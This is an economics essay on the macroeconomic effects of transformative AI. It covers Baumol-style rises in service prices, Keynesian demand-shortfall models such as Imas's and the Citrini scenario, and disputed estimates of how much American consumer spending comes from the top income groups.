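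Imas suggests asking people, one service at a time, how much more they would pay for a human to perform a given task, and how that premium responds to price. The results would support Imas's view only if the premium were large for ordinary services such as tutoring and home care, and grew with income. Even then, Trammell could object that the survey held the range of products fixed. A better test would follow the same households over several years in markets where machines compete directly with people, such as taxis, therapy and tutoring. Imas is probably right if households that get richer keep spending a constant or rising share of their budgets on the human version as new machine products arrive, while Trammell is probably right if that share shrinks even among the rich.

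The dispute matters little for prices in 2030, since few people expect robots to cut hair or bathe the elderly on a large scale by then. It matters more for services that can be delivered through a screen, such as tutoring and counselling, because AI versions already exist.

### How far pay and prices could rise

In the extreme scenario of *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, pay outside cognitive occupations is 33.6% higher by 2030 than on the no-AI path. AI does not make these workers more productive in the model, so the cost of their services rises by the same percentage relative to the general price level. The increase is 5.9% in the substantial scenario and 1.1% in the modest one.

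Prices would rise by less than pay, because services have other costs. If wages make up 70% of a garage's costs, and the rest follow the general price level, a 33.6% rise in pay adds about 24% to the price of a repair. AI could reduce the increase further by taking over scheduling, billing and paperwork. If a care assistant could then look after 10% more clients, the labour cost per client would rise by 21% instead of 34%.

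Roughly four-fifths of the 33.6% pay rise comes from the difficulty of changing occupation. If office workers could switch freely, everybody would earn the same wage, which the paper's formulas imply would be only about 7% above the no-AI path. In the substantial scenario, this common wage would be about 2% higher than without AI, compared with the 5.9% that workers outside cognitive occupations gain when switching is difficult.

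Pay in other occupations also depends on how quickly pay for cognitive work adjusts. It ends up 21.1% above the no-AI path when cognitive pay adjusts slowly (a wage rigidity of 0.9), and 70.1% above it when cognitive pay adjusts immediately. In this model, services therefore become most expensive when there is almost no unemployment. The 70.1% figure is probably too high, and the accompanying 42% fall in cognitive pay too large, because so few people in the model leave for better-paid work.

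Even the 33.6% is doubtful as an average. In that scenario, nearly 18% of cognitive workers are unemployed while cooks and cleaners earn a third more than they otherwise would. Becoming an electrician takes years of training and a licence, but many unemployed office workers could learn to clean houses or work in a kitchen within weeks. They probably would, so pay in those jobs would rise much less or even fall. A more realistic scenario would have prices rise a lot for electrical work and plumbing but only a little for cleaning and restaurant meals.

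Telephone operators are a historical example of such crowding. Imas told Patel that automatic exchanges replaced them over about twenty years from 1920. The operators found other work, but mostly in jobs that paid less.

Earlier shifts towards services may have been easier than one caused by an AI boom would be. From 1950 until just before the pandemic, American consumer spending on services rose from 25% to 45% of GDP, while spending on goods fell from 40% to 25%, according to Apricitas' *The Interpersonal Economy*. Most of the additional service workers were people new to paid work, especially women, and few came from factories. An AI boom would instead require people to change occupations mid-career.

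Robots would limit how much people could charge for in-person services. Suppose an hour of human home care costs $30 and a robot could provide the same care for $33. If higher pay for carers raised the price to $40, families would switch to robots, so the price of human care could not stay much above $33. If families would pay 20% more for a human, the limit would be $39.60. The premium that Imas and Trammell disagree about would then determine how much carers could earn. If it leaves out robots, the Anthropic Institute's model would be unreliable for a scenario set in 2040.

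### Who gains and who pays

People who provide in-person services gain from higher prices, since most of the extra money goes to them. How much a customer loses depends on how much of these services the customer buys compared with other people, because when services become more expensive relative to the average price level, other things must become cheaper relative to it.

Suppose in-person services make up 10% of average household spending and their price rises by a third relative to average consumer prices. Everything else then becomes 3.7% cheaper relative to that average. Measured the same way, the cost of living rises by 5.6% for a family with two children in day care that spends 25% of its budget on in-person services, and falls by 1.9% for a household that spends 5%.

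Income changes widen the difference. If the parents in the first family do office work and their pay is 11.5% below the no-AI path, as in the extreme scenario, they can afford about 16% less than without AI. If the second household lives on a care assistant's wage that has risen by a third, it can afford about 36% more. The losers in such a scenario are mainly middle-income office workers with young children or frail parents.

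Shareholders also pay more for household help, but their incomes have risen much faster than its price. Only about 13% more people work outside cognitive occupations than would have otherwise, and each produces no more than before. If the rich buy much more care, cooking and cleaning, other households will have to buy less. Higher prices would push middle-income parents to do more of this work themselves, or to leave their jobs to do it.

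Schooling may not follow the same pattern, because the model counts teachers and nurses as cognitive workers, whose pay falls along with that of accountants in the extreme scenario. An hour of teaching therefore becomes cheaper, while an hour of childcare becomes much more expensive. This mostly results from how the model groups occupations, since a class of eight-year-olds needs an adult present as much as a nursery does. A scenario in which school fees soar should explicitly assume that AI cannot replace teachers and that schools must raise teachers' pay to stop them from leaving for better-paid in-person work.

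Where governments pay for care and schooling, taxpayers bear the cost. They could afford it, because GDP grows by more than the cost of these services. But wages would make up a shrinking share of national income, so a government that relies on payroll and income taxes might have to cut services during a boom unless it taxed capital more heavily.

### Telling AI apart from other causes

A rise in the price of care or repairs would not be enough to show that AI was responsible. American service prices also depend on the construction of data centres, on immigration policy and on the ageing of the population. Pay and employment together help to distinguish these causes:

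| Cause | Pay | Employment | Where the effect should be strongest |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI raises productivity in other work | Up | Up | Most in-person jobs, in every region |
| Data-centre construction | Up | Up | Electricians, pipefitters and other building trades near the sites |
| Tighter immigration policy | Up | Down | Jobs that many immigrants do, such as roofing, cleaning and home care |
| Ageing population | Up | Up | Care for older people |
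| Displaced office workers look for service jobs | Down | Up | Jobs that need little training |

AI can raise electricians' pay through data-centre construction as well as through the Baumol effect, and the two are easy to confuse. A company that builds a data centre hires electricians before its AI has made anyone more productive, and their pay could fall again when the building stops. Rising pay for electricians is therefore evidence of an investment boom, and would be evidence of a lasting change in relative prices only if it also occurred in places without data centres and continued after construction slowed.

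Population ageing is more predictable. The oldest baby boomers turned 80 in 2026, and demand for home care would be rising even without AI. Ageing should have little effect on demand for childcare or car repair.

Barbers, childcare workers and car mechanics are better than electricians or home carers for testing whether AI is raising the price of human services in general, because data centres and population ageing have little effect on demand for their work. If AI is having this effect, their pay should grow faster than pay in office jobs, and their employment should not fall. Comparing cities with many and few immigrants would help to isolate the effect of immigration policy.

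In 2025, real wages in the United States grew more slowly for the lowest-paid quarter of workers, which includes many cooks, cleaners and care assistants, than for the best-paid quarter, according to Minneapolis Fed figures cited by Rugaber. A shortage of in-person workers should have narrowed this wage gap, as the tight job market did in 2023 and 2024. But the figures do not separate in-person jobs from others, and a weaker job market could have hidden a small effect of AI.

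Any such effect would have been tiny in 2025, because the Anthropic Institute's scenarios hardly differ from the no-AI path before 2027. If the effect were spread evenly from mid-2026 to the start of 2030, pay growth outside cognitive occupations would rise by about 1.6 percentage points a year in the substantial scenario and by more than 8 points a year in the extreme one. The larger increase would be easy to detect. The smaller one would be hard to attribute to AI without detailed comparisons between occupations, since real wage growth for the lowest-paid quarter slowed by 2.4 points between 2023–24 and 2025 for ordinary reasons.

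## Checking who buys the extra output

In a standard growth model, saving automatically becomes investment, so demand cannot fall short, however unequal incomes become. Such a model therefore cannot be used to test whether spending by the rich would sustain a boom.

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* uses a model of this kind, as its authors acknowledge. Because the prices of goods adjust freely, the model cannot produce a feedback loop in which layoffs reduce spending and lower spending causes more layoffs. The authors also leave open how output divides between consumption and investment, partly because foreigners might finance some of the new capital. The 32% rise in GDP in their extreme scenario is therefore what the economy could produce if there were enough buyers.

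In Keynesian models, spending determines output, so demand can fall short. These models are often more realistic over a few years, while wages, prices and interest rates are still adjusting.

### A model in which spending sets output

Imas's *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?* starts with an island where 100 workers and 10 owners live on fish and coconuts. Each owner wants 10 fish and 10 coconuts a day and no more. When machines take over the fishing, workers move to the coconut groves, still earn wages, and can afford more fish. When machines take over the coconut groves too, the workers earn nothing. The only demand left is then the owners' 200 units a day, although the machines could produce 10,000.

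The formal version has one main equation:

output = baseline consumption + average MPC × output

Baseline consumption is spending that does not depend on income. It rises when prices fall, but only up to a limit, because people eventually have enough of most things. The average MPC weights workers and owners by their shares of income. Imas gives workers an MPC of 0.9 and owners 0.2. With a labour share of 60% and baseline consumption of 38:

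average MPC = 0.60 × 0.9 + 0.40 × 0.2 = 0.62

output = 38 ÷ (1 − 0.62) = 100

AI then lowers prices by 30% and the labour share to 5%. Baseline consumption rises only to 40, and the average MPC drops to 0.235:

output = 40 ÷ (1 − 0.235) = 52

Output falls by almost half, even though the economy could produce far more than before.

A less extreme fall in the labour share can also reduce output. If *s* is the new labour share, the average MPC is 0.2 + 0.7*s*. If baseline consumption grows by a factor *g*, output stays at 100 or more only when 38*g* ÷ (0.8 − 0.7*s*) is at least 100. Solving for *s* gives the labour share below which output falls:

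threshold = (0.8 − 0.38*g*) ÷ 0.7

| Growth factor of baseline consumption (*g*) | 1.00 | 1.05 | 1.25 | 1.50 | 2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labour share below which output falls | 60% | 57% | 46% | 33% | 0% |

Imas's claim that the labour share would have to collapse before output fell is true only if cheaper goods lead people to buy much more. In the worked example, baseline consumption grows by about 5%, and a fall in the labour share from 60% to 57% is enough to make output fall. The American labour share has fallen further than that since 1980 while output kept growing, so something the simple model leaves out must have replaced the lost spending over those decades.

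The model may be too optimistic about baseline consumption, which stays at $40 after the collapse even though workers earn less than $3 out of an output of $52. Somebody has to pay for that consumption from owners' income, savings, loans or government benefits. If half of baseline consumption disappeared along with the wages, output would fall to about $26.

### How strong the assumptions are

The assumption that owners have all they want is the easiest to attack. Imas takes the idea from the economist Luis Garicano, who uses the example of artificial light. Its real price fell by a factor of 40,000 between 1800 and the 1990s, but nobody wanted 40,000 times as much light. People do tire of particular goods, but so far they have kept spending on others. Imas accepts that the rich might spend heavily on products that do not exist yet, such as treatments to extend life. Trammell's argument about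 new products, which counts against Imas's view of human services, is also a reason to expect the rich to keep spending.

Giving all workers the same MPC is another simplification. In the model from *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* (2026), a household's MPC depends on how close it is to its borrowing limit, so people with little wealth cut back most when they lose income. The paper also cites Pew Research Center figures showing that the jobs most exposed to AI pay $33 an hour, compared with $20 for the least exposed. Many displaced office workers would have savings and could keep spending for a while. But if they expected lower pay for the rest of their careers, they would eventually have to cut their spending by nearly as much as their income fell.

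The first version of Imas's model also has no investment, so whatever owners save simply vanishes from demand. A second version adds investment equal to 15% of output, enough to replace 5% of the capital stock each year when capital is worth three years' output. To start from an output of 100, baseline consumption must now be 23. If the labour share falls to 5% and baseline consumption does not grow:

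output = 23 ÷ (1 − 0.235 − 0.15) = 37

The result is worse than in the case without investment because firms with fewer customers also order fewer machines. To keep output at 100, investment would have to rise from 15 to more than 50. Imas considers that unrealistic unless many more profitable projects appear, but a take-off might create them.

Finally, the model assumes that governments do nothing while output falls by half. Imas thinks they would act well before then. Imas concludes that AI will probably not shrink the economy, because that would require near-total automation, owners who don't want to consume more, savings that sit idle and governments that don't act, all at the same time. Weak demand could still hold growth near the low end of current forecasts.

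### What can fill the gap

Imas's model and the Anthropic Institute's both start from a labour share of 60%, so the labour shares from one can be put into the other. The table does this with baseline consumption of 40 and GDP of 100 on the no-AI path. The last three rows are alternatives, any one of which would fill the gap.

| | Substantial, 2030 | Extreme, 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Labour share | 56.1% | 45.2% |
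| What the economy could produce | 108 | 132 |
| Output if nothing fills the gap | 98 | 83 |
| Owners' MPC needed to buy everything | 0.29 | 0.53 |
| Transfers from owners to workers needed | 5% of GDP | 26% of GDP |
| Other extra spending needed | $4 | $24 |

These figures are rough and depend on Imas's values for the MPCs. But they show that the substantial scenario requires only a small change in somebody's behaviour, while the extreme one requires a large new source of demand.

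For the rich to provide the needed demand, they would have to spend 53 cents of each dollar of income instead of 20, on top of baseline consumption. Rising share prices could encourage them to spend more. Transfers add less spending than they seem to, because owners would have spent part of the money anyway. Moving a dollar from an owner to a worker adds only 70 cents of spending. A government could raise spending more per dollar by borrowing instead of taxing. *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, 2026) examines what AI scenarios with a higher capital share would mean for federal debt.

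Investment could easily make up the missing $24 for a time. In the Anthropic Institute's model, an economy with a GDP of $100 has about $348 of capital. In the extreme scenario, that stock becomes 56% larger within three and a half years, so investors would have to spend more than $50 a year on top of ordinary investment, over twice the missing amount. Even in the substantial scenario, extra investment would average roughly 12% to 14% of GDP. By comparison, Citadel Securities' *2026 global intelligence crisis* (2026) puts spending on AI infrastructure at about 2% of American GDP in early 2026.

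During such a build-out, the economy would have too little output to meet demand, rather than too few buyers. Households would have to consume less than they wanted, or the country would have to import much of the equipment. This is another reason to doubt that capital could grow as fast as the extreme scenario assumes.

Once the build-out ends, firms only have to replace the extra capital as it wears out and expand it in line with normal growth. With the paper's depreciation rate of 5% a year and growth of 2%, this takes about $14 a year, which leaves $10 of the $24 unfilled. If the new capital is mostly chips, which firms replace sooner, and 10% of it wears out each year, the spending rises to nearly the whole $24. Anyone proposing a scenario in which investment takes the place of consumption therefore needs to explain what happens after the data centres are built.

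Investment also depends on expected sales. A company builds a data centre because it expects customers to pay for the computing, and those customers are mostly firms that sell to households. An economy could in principle keep investing most of its output in machines that build more machines, as in the fully automated economies described earlier. But the owners of capital would have to keep wanting more of it, even though little of the output would reach consumers for a long time.

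Exports can help one country at the expense of others. If AI displaces workers everywhere, every country will want to export more, but none will have spare demand. Foreign investment has the opposite effect. When foreigners put more money into American data centres than Americans invest abroad, the United States must import more than it exports by the same amount, so some of the demand for machines goes to foreign factories.

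### When lower interest rates help

If people want to save more than firms want to invest, interest rates should fall. Cheaper borrowing makes more projects worth building, raises the price of shares and houses, and encourages households to spend. The natural rate of interest is the rate that would keep everyone who wants a job employed. As long as a central bank can set its rate that low, it can turn extra saving into investment or consumption.

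Interest rates cannot go much below zero, because savers can hold cash instead. Investment depends on the real rate, which is the interest rate minus inflation. If AI made prices fall by 1% a year, an interest rate of zero would be a real rate of 1%. If full employment required a real rate of minus 2%, the real rate would be stuck three points too high. In this situation, which economists call a liquidity trap, output would have to fall until people were too poor to save more than firms wanted to invest.

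Early in an AI boom, the problem is more likely to be too much demand than too little. The Jackpot's *Macroeconomic Policies for AI* describes two stages. At first, heavy investment raises the natural rate of interest. Later, weak consumption by workers lowers it, possibly below zero, and output, employment and investment all suffer. The economists Fornaro and Wolf find a similar pattern in a formal model of automation. They think the first stage is difficult too, because AI makes it harder for a central bank to keep both inflation and unemployment low. If companies are competing for chips and electricians while office workers lose their jobs, lower interest rates help the office workers but add to inflation.

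Kevin Warsh was more optimistic when he was the nominee to lead the US Federal Reserve. He argued that productivity gains from AI would let the Fed cut rates without causing inflation, Axios reported. That would be right if AI increased supply faster than it increased investment. Going by the build-out figures above, a fast take-off would probably increase investment faster at first. Fornaro and Wolf favour employment subsidies and lower taxes on labour, which reduce firms' costs and support workers' incomes.

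Lower rates can also weaken demand later. The economists Atif Mian, Ludwig Straub and Amir Sufi call this "indebted demand". Suppose a rich household lends $100 to a poorer one at 5% interest. The borrower spends the $100 this year, which supports demand, then pays the lender $5 a year from next year until the loan is repaid. If the borrower's MPC is 0.9 and the lender's is 0.2, the borrower spends $4.50 less in each of those years and the lender spends $1 more, so total spending is $3.50 lower. Keeping demand up then requires more borrowing at even lower rates.

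In a K-shaped economy, shareholders could support consumption by lending to the households that were losing income. This might work for several years, during which the spending figures would look healthy. A scenario should therefore track household debt as well as consumption, since two economies with the same spending can differ greatly in financial health.

### Decline through too little saving

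Imas also summarizes a model by Seth Benzell and colleagues, *Robots Are Us*, in which AI makes an economy poorer for the opposite reason. Firms sell everything they produce, but people save too little to maintain the capital stock.

People in this model live for two periods, working when young and saving part of their wages to live on when old. Their savings fund all the economy's capital. High-tech workers write code, which machines use to make goods, while other workers provide services that nobody can automate. Technology then improves so that code stays useful for longer, which at first raises coders' pay. But old code accumulates until firms have little reason to pay for new code. Coders move into services, wages fall for everyone, and the young save less. The capital stock then shrinks, which lowers wages further.

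In one simulation where young people save a small part of their income, national income rises by 7.8% and then falls to 4.2% below where it started. In the long run, the capital stock is 65% smaller, wages are 25% lower and people are worse off, although the economy has more software than ever. When people save much more, the same technology leaves them permanently better off.

Each period in this model lasts 30 to 40 years, so it has little bearing on scenarios for 2030. It also fits K-shaped growth poorly. The decline in Benzell's model happens because savings from wages fund the capital stock, whereas in a K-shaped economy most saving comes from wealthy owners, whose incomes are rising. If these owners save heavily, the economy risks too little spending. The decline would be more likely if they spent their gains freely, as proponents of the plutonomy argument expect.

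### Why firms might automate too much

In *The AI Layoff Trap*, Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026) explain why a company would keep laying off workers even when it can see demand falling. Each company keeps all the savings from replacing its own workers but bears only a small part of the resulting loss in sales, because those workers spent most of their pay at other companies.

Take ten identical firms and a worker who earns $100, and use the paper's illustrative values. AI can do the job for $30, so the firm saves $70. The worker replaces 30% of the lost pay through a new job or benefits, and used to spend half of any income on the industry's products. The industry therefore loses $35 of sales:

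lost sales = 0.5 × (1 − 0.3) × $100 = $35

The firm that laid off the worker bears only a tenth of this, or $3.50. Each further job costs more to automate than the last, so the firm keeps automating until the cost of fitting AI into the next job reaches $66.50. If the ten firms decided together, they would stop when that cost reached $35. Acting separately, they automate 1.9 times as many jobs as would maximize their joint profits. With a very large number of firms, the figure is 2.

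Firms that understand this would still automate, since any firm that held back alone would give up its savings and lose most of the sales anyway. A monopolist would take the whole loss into account. Of the policies the paper considers, only a tax on each automated job ($31.50 in this example) fully corrects the problem. A basic income would support sales but give firms no reason to automate less.

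In the model, prices fall until customers buy everything the firms make, so there is no slump of unsold goods like the one the paper's title suggests. The harm is lower profits and wages, measured in money. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas accept that when AI also raises output, this measure understates what consumers gain from lower prices. The basic model also leaves out much of the spending that could replace that of workers. The $30 that the firm pays for AI never returns to the industry, although in a whole economy it would be somebody's income. Owners buy none of the industry's products. In an extension where they do, the problem disappears if they spend half of their profits on those products. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas argue that a model of one industry understates the danger, because layoffs reduce spending in other industries as well. By the same reasoning, such a model also leaves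 out spending that comes back from other industries.

The model provides a useful test. Cheaper production normally raises profits, so falling profits during mass layoffs would be a sign that firms were destroying their own market. According to the paper, displacement has not yet been large enough to cause such a fall in profits.

*Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* (Chen, 2026) models a feedback loop in which firms replace workers with AI, labour income and demand fall, and firms respond by adopting more AI. The creation of new work counteracts this loop. The outcome depends on how fast AI improves, how quickly firms adopt it and how quickly new jobs appear.

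### The Citrini scenario

The best-known story about a demand shortfall is *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*, which Citrini Research published on 22 February 2026 with Alap Shah as co-author. It is written as a memo from June 2028, and the authors call it a scenario, not a prediction.

In the story, companies begin laying off office workers in early 2026. Profits and share prices rise, and the companies spend much of what they save on more AI. Displaced workers cut their spending or take jobs such as driving for Uber, which lowers pay in those jobs too. Companies that sell to these people lose revenue and protect their profits by buying AI and laying off more staff. By June 2028, unemployment is 10.2%, share prices are 38% below their October 2026 peak, and the labour share has fallen from 56% in 2024 to 46%.

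The Anthropic Institute's extreme scenario has nearly the same labour share as Citrini's story (45%) and slightly higher unemployment (11.9%), yet its GDP is 32% above the no-AI path, while Citrini's economy has been in recession since early 2027. Much of the difference comes from their assumptions about demand, so a forecast of mass unemployment is not enough to predict whether output will boom or shrink.

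Citrini uses the term "Ghost GDP" for output that appears in the national accounts but never circulates among households. The essay also explains why companies keep buying AI when consumer spending is weak. A company that used to spend $100 million a year on staff and $5 million on AI now spends $70 million on staff and $20 million on AI. Its AI budget has quadrupled while its total costs have fallen by $15 million, so even a company with falling sales has reason to buy more.

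In the same example, employees lose $30 million, AI suppliers gain $15 million, and the company's owners gain $15 million in profit. If all the gains go to people with an MPC of 0.2 and the employees' MPC is 0.9, consumption falls by $21 million. The winners would have to invest $21 million of their $30 million to make up for it. If the company instead passed its $15 million saving on to customers through lower prices, and they spent 90% of it on other things, consumption would fall by $10.5 million.

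Debt makes matters worse in the second half of the story. Software companies default on loans from private lenders, and life insurers hold many of those loans. Office workers with excellent credit records struggle to repay their share of $13 trillion in mortgages. Tax revenue falls 12% below official projections as more people need help.

Citrini argues that interest rate cuts can calm financial markets but cannot fix the underlying problem, because no rate cut will make a $180,000 product manager competitive with an AI agent that costs $200 a month. This argument is weak because rate cuts work by raising spending elsewhere, which creates other jobs, even if that manager's job is lost. In Citrini's scenario, the ten-year bond yield is still 3.2% after a sharp fall, so borrowing costs have room to fall further. The argument would be stronger if AI could also do any new jobs, but Citrini claims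 this for most office work and not for construction, health care or the trades.

### The market reaction and the replies

A social media post launching the essay got 19 million views within a day, according to Axios. On Monday 23 February the Dow Jones index fell by about 800 points. Hybrid Horizons' *The 2028 Global Intelligence Dividend* (2026) puts IBM's fall that day at about 13%. Krugman, in *When Extraterrestrials Attacked the Stock Market*, thought the essay might have contributed, but investors were also worried about new tariffs and a possible attack on Iran. The reaction shows that the scenario frightened people, but it isn't evidence that the scenario was right.

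Krugman's main objection is that if AI makes some industries much more productive, their prices fall, everyone else's income buys more, and those people spend more. He thinks AI could cause a recession only if the losers were so deep in debt that they cut their spending by much more than the winners raised theirs, and he knows of no evidence that their debts are that large.

Krugman is right that lower prices replace some of the lost demand, and in the example above they halved the shortfall. But even without debt, a difference in MPCs can make losers cut back more than winners spend, if profits absorb most of the gains and neither investment nor lower interest rates make up for it. Citrini's story also includes debt, the exception Krugman allows, since its office workers have large mortgages. How many of them could keep paying after losing half their income is still in dispute.

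Citadel Securities, a large trading firm, published a reply by Frank Flight two days after the essay. On the mechanism, Flight argues that owners spend less of each extra dollar than workers do but still spend some of it, and that the profits they save can finance investment. He also argues that democratic governments would probably respond with transfers or regulation, and that rapid automation would raise the price of computing until people were cheaper than AI for some tasks.

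The last point contradicts Citrini's claim that the spiral has no natural brake. This brake is only temporary if high prices lead companies to build more data centres, but that construction also creates demand. Falling wages are another brake because they reduce what a company saves by automating. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas point out that this second brake works by making workers poorer, so it slows layoffs without restoring much spending.

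Flight also argues that output cannot rise while demand collapses, since the two are equal in the national accounts. This rules out Ghost GDP as a lasting condition, but not a slump in which output and spending fall together, as they do from early 2027 in Citrini's story.

Other objections concern only how likely the scenario is. Flight notes that unemployment was 4.28%, that job postings for software engineers had risen 11% in a year, and that daily use of AI at work was roughly stable. He expects adoption to be slow at first, then fast, then slow again, as with earlier technologies. This was all good evidence that the spiral had not begun in February 2026, but it doesn't show what would happen if companies did start replacing office workers quickly.

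Arguments from history are similar. Lichtenberg (2026), in *‘Ghost GDP,’ a white-collar recession, and the death of friction*, reports that Tom Lee of the research firm Fundstrat likes to cite frozen food, which he credits with helping to shrink farming from 30–40% of jobs to 2–5% while people found other work. Ernie Tedeschi, the chief economist at Stripe, wrote on X that a new shock usually turns out not to be fundamentally different from earlier ones. These are reasonable starting points for a forecast. Citrini answers that AI could learn the new jobs too, and we can't tell from past technologies whether it will.

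Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay* that the technology analyst Paul Kedrosky had raised the "Engels' pause" as a historical parallel that might support Citrini. The economist Robert Allen gave this name to the decades of the late 18th and early 19th centuries when British output per person grew but wages stagnated. Workers fared badly, as in Citrini's story, but output kept growing for decades, so profits must have returned to the economy as investment, consumption or loans. The Engels' pause is therefore better evidence that K-shaped growth can last than that it ends in a collapse of demand. However, growth was much slower than it would be in a take-off, so investors had far more time to find uses for their profits.

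## Measuring how much spending comes from wealthy households

The top 10% of earners account for nearly half of American consumer spending according to an estimate by the research firm Moody's Analytics, but less than a quarter according to the main government survey. Writers who expect the rich to sustain an AI boom often say that the rich already seem to be sustaining the American economy, and they usually cite the Moody's estimate.

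### How Moody's reaches its estimate

Moody's does not observe what anybody buys. As Horwich (2026), in *Have U.S. consumers gone "K-shaped"?*, explains, the firm combines Federal Reserve data on flows of financial assets with the Fed's survey of household wealth to estimate how much each income group saves. Whatever disposable income remains counts as spending:

spending = disposable income − estimated saving

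Alan Greenspan, then chairman of the Fed, came up with the idea in the late 1990s. According to Advisor Perspectives (2026), the Fed economists Dean Maki and Michael Palumbo turned it into a method in 2001. Kapur and colleagues used Maki and Palumbo's saving rates in *Plutonomy*, so the Moody's estimate and the plutonomy argument are not independent evidence.

Any error in the estimates of income or saving carries over to the estimate of spending. Moody's put the top tenth's share of spending at 49.2% in mid-2025, but after adjusting its method for taxes, it estimated 45.8% for the whole year.

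Even the lower figure, 45.8%, is hard to believe. The economist Antoine Levy points out that the top tenth receive about half of income before tax but, by most estimates, only 30% to 37% after taxes and transfers. Suppose their after-tax share is 35%, and households as a whole save 5% of their disposable income. Of each $100 of disposable income, households would spend $95, and the top tenth would account for $43.50 of that spending while receiving only $35 of the income. Some retired millionaires do spend more than their income by drawing on their assets, but a tenth of all households could hardly do so year after year. If the top tenth saved 10% of their income, their share of spending would be 33%.

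Mark Zandi, who produces the estimates at Moody's, would not "die on the hill" of 45%, but insists that the share has risen a lot over the past 30 to 35 years. Benjamin Hoham and Fang Yang of the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas applied a version of the method to the top 20% and found a much smaller rise than Zandi did. That group's share was already 53% by the 1990s and has averaged 56.5% so far in the 2020s.

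### Surveys and official accounts

The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) asks households directly about their spending in its Consumer Expenditure Survey, which combines about 20,000 interviews with about 11,000 spending diaries. In 2024, the top 10% of households by income accounted for 22.9% of spending, down slightly from 23.5% ten years earlier.

This figure is probably too low. The survey captures less than 60% of the consumer spending in the national accounts, partly because it leaves out things like health care that employers and governments pay for. People also forget some of what they spend, especially on gambling, alcohol and subscriptions, and the highest earners are the most reluctant to answer.

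A prototype government series scales up the survey's spending totals to match the national accounts. Horwich reports that the top tenth's share in this series was 25.7% in 2023, compared with 26.3% in 2000. According to BLS, statisticians first adjust spending upwards for the top 5% of spenders. Then, in each of 150 categories, they distribute the spending that the survey missed among households in proportion to what each reported. If the rich underreport their restaurant spending by a larger fraction than other people do, the second step still assigns them too little.

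Income is also an imperfect guide to who spends most. In 2023, only 4.3% of households were in the top tenth for both income and spending, according to the agency that compiles the national accounts (BEA, 2026). These households received 15.6% of disposable income and accounted for 13.3% of spending.

News reports often mix up the income groups. Fox Business' *America's wealthiest households driving nearly half of consumer spending* gives a Moody's figure for the top 10%, who earn about $250,000 or more. *The richest 20% are the only ones powering the U.S. economy* (Pringle, 2026) gives one for households earning $200,000 or more, which Moody's treats as the top 20%. A few months earlier, Zandi had put the threshold for the top 20% at $175,000 in a post. Beacon Economics quotes the post and calls it almost certainly wrong about both the level and the trend.

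Moody's also revises its past estimates. Fox Business described 49.7% as a record, but Bloomberg's *Top 10% of Earners Drive a Growing Share of US Consumer Spending* (2025) later reported 49.2%, which was then the highest figure in the series. The table also includes an estimate from the research firm Pantheon Macroeconomics (2026).

| Group | Share of spending | Measure | Period | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
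| Top 10% (about $250,000 or more) | 49.7% | Moody's, before tax correction | Early 2025 | Fox Business |
| Top 10% | 49.2% | Moody's, before tax correction | Second quarter of 2025 | Bloomberg |
| Top 10% | 45.8% | Moody's, after tax correction | 2025 | Advisor Perspectives |
| Top 10% | 25.7% | BLS survey, scaled to the national accounts | 2023 | Horwich |
| Top 10% | 22.9% | BLS survey | 2024 | Advisor Perspectives |
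| Top 20% ($200,000 or more) | 60% | Moody's | Early 2026 | Pringle |
| Top 20% (over $175,000) | Nearly 60% | Moody's | Third quarter of 2025 | Beacon Economics |
| Top 20% | 56.5% | Dallas Fed, similar method to Moody's | Average for the 2020s | Advisor Perspectives |
| Top 20% | 40% | Pantheon | Last 25 years | Pantheon Macroeconomics |
| Top 20% | 38.3% | BLS survey | Average for the 2020s | Advisor Perspectives |

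A share of about 30% for the top tenth would fit both Levy's figures and the known gaps in the survey, though nobody has measured the share well. In a scenario where the top tenth raise total consumption by 10% on their own, they would have to spend 22% more if their share is 45.8%, but 33% more if it is 30%.

### The gap since 2023

The rich could account for a large share of spending without that share growing. To test for K-shaped growth, economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York therefore tracked how fast each income group's spending grew. *Tracking the K-Shaped Economy* (2026), a post on the bank's blog, Liberty Street Economics, describes their data, which the market research firm Numerator collects by recording the purchases of 200,000 consumers. The economists looked at retail spending excluding cars and checked that the total closely followed the Census Bureau's retail figures.

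They also adjusted for inflation separately for each group. A household that spends more of its budget on food and petrol loses more when those prices rise, so they weighted price changes in each city by what people at each income level buy.

From January 2023 to March 2026, real retail spending grew by about 7.6% among households earning more than $125,000, about 3% among those earning $40,000 to $125,000, and just over 1% among those earning less than $40,000, according to Axios' *NY Fed confirms economy's K-shaped dynamics*. From 2018 to early 2022, spending had mostly grown faster among lower-income groups.

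The data cover services poorly, so they could miss some spending by the highest-income households. Households earning over $250,000 increased their retail spending less than those in the bracket just below, perhaps because they spend more on expensive restaurants, entertainment and education. A reader of the blog objected that fixed income brackets could exaggerate growth at the top, since only the top bracket has no upper limit. The economists replied that using percentiles gives similar results over such a short period.

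The size of the gap is less certain than its direction. Business Report describes an earlier release of the data, in which real growth since 2023 was 2.3%, 1.6% and 0.9% for the same three groups. The bank probably changed its method or revised the data, because a few more months of spending could not have raised the top figure from 2.3% to 7.6%.

A second post, Liberty Street Economics' *Explaining the K-Shaped Economy* (2026), considers wages, inflation and wealth as possible causes. Wages are a poor explanation because the lowest-paid workers had the fastest wage growth in parts of 2023 and 2024. Low-income households faced higher inflation than average, but the clearest divergence was in wealth. Since early 2023, the real net worth of the top 1% by income has grown by more than 25%, mostly through financial assets, while that of the middle 40% has grown by less than 10%.

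The economists compared trends but did not estimate how much of the spending gap comes from wealth. Much of the gap opened in 2023, just after pandemic benefits for low- and middle-income households expired, and Horwich found that it had been mostly stable in nominal terms since then. That pattern fits the end of pandemic support better than it fits rising share prices. If share prices were the main cause, the gap should have kept widening as the AI boom continued.

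### Evidence against a widening gap

Pantheon finds that the top 20% of households have accounted for a steady 40% of spending for 25 years, including 2025. Axios' *Economists are questioning the K-shaped narrative* reports that Pantheon's Samuel Tombs also found that spending did not grow fastest on the things rich people buy most. Spending on clothes, where the top 20% account for about a third of sales, rose 6% in 2025, while car sales, where they account for two-thirds, rose only 2%. This test is indirect, since the rich could be buying more within a category while others buy less, but it is evidence against the idea that the rich produced most of the growth in spending.

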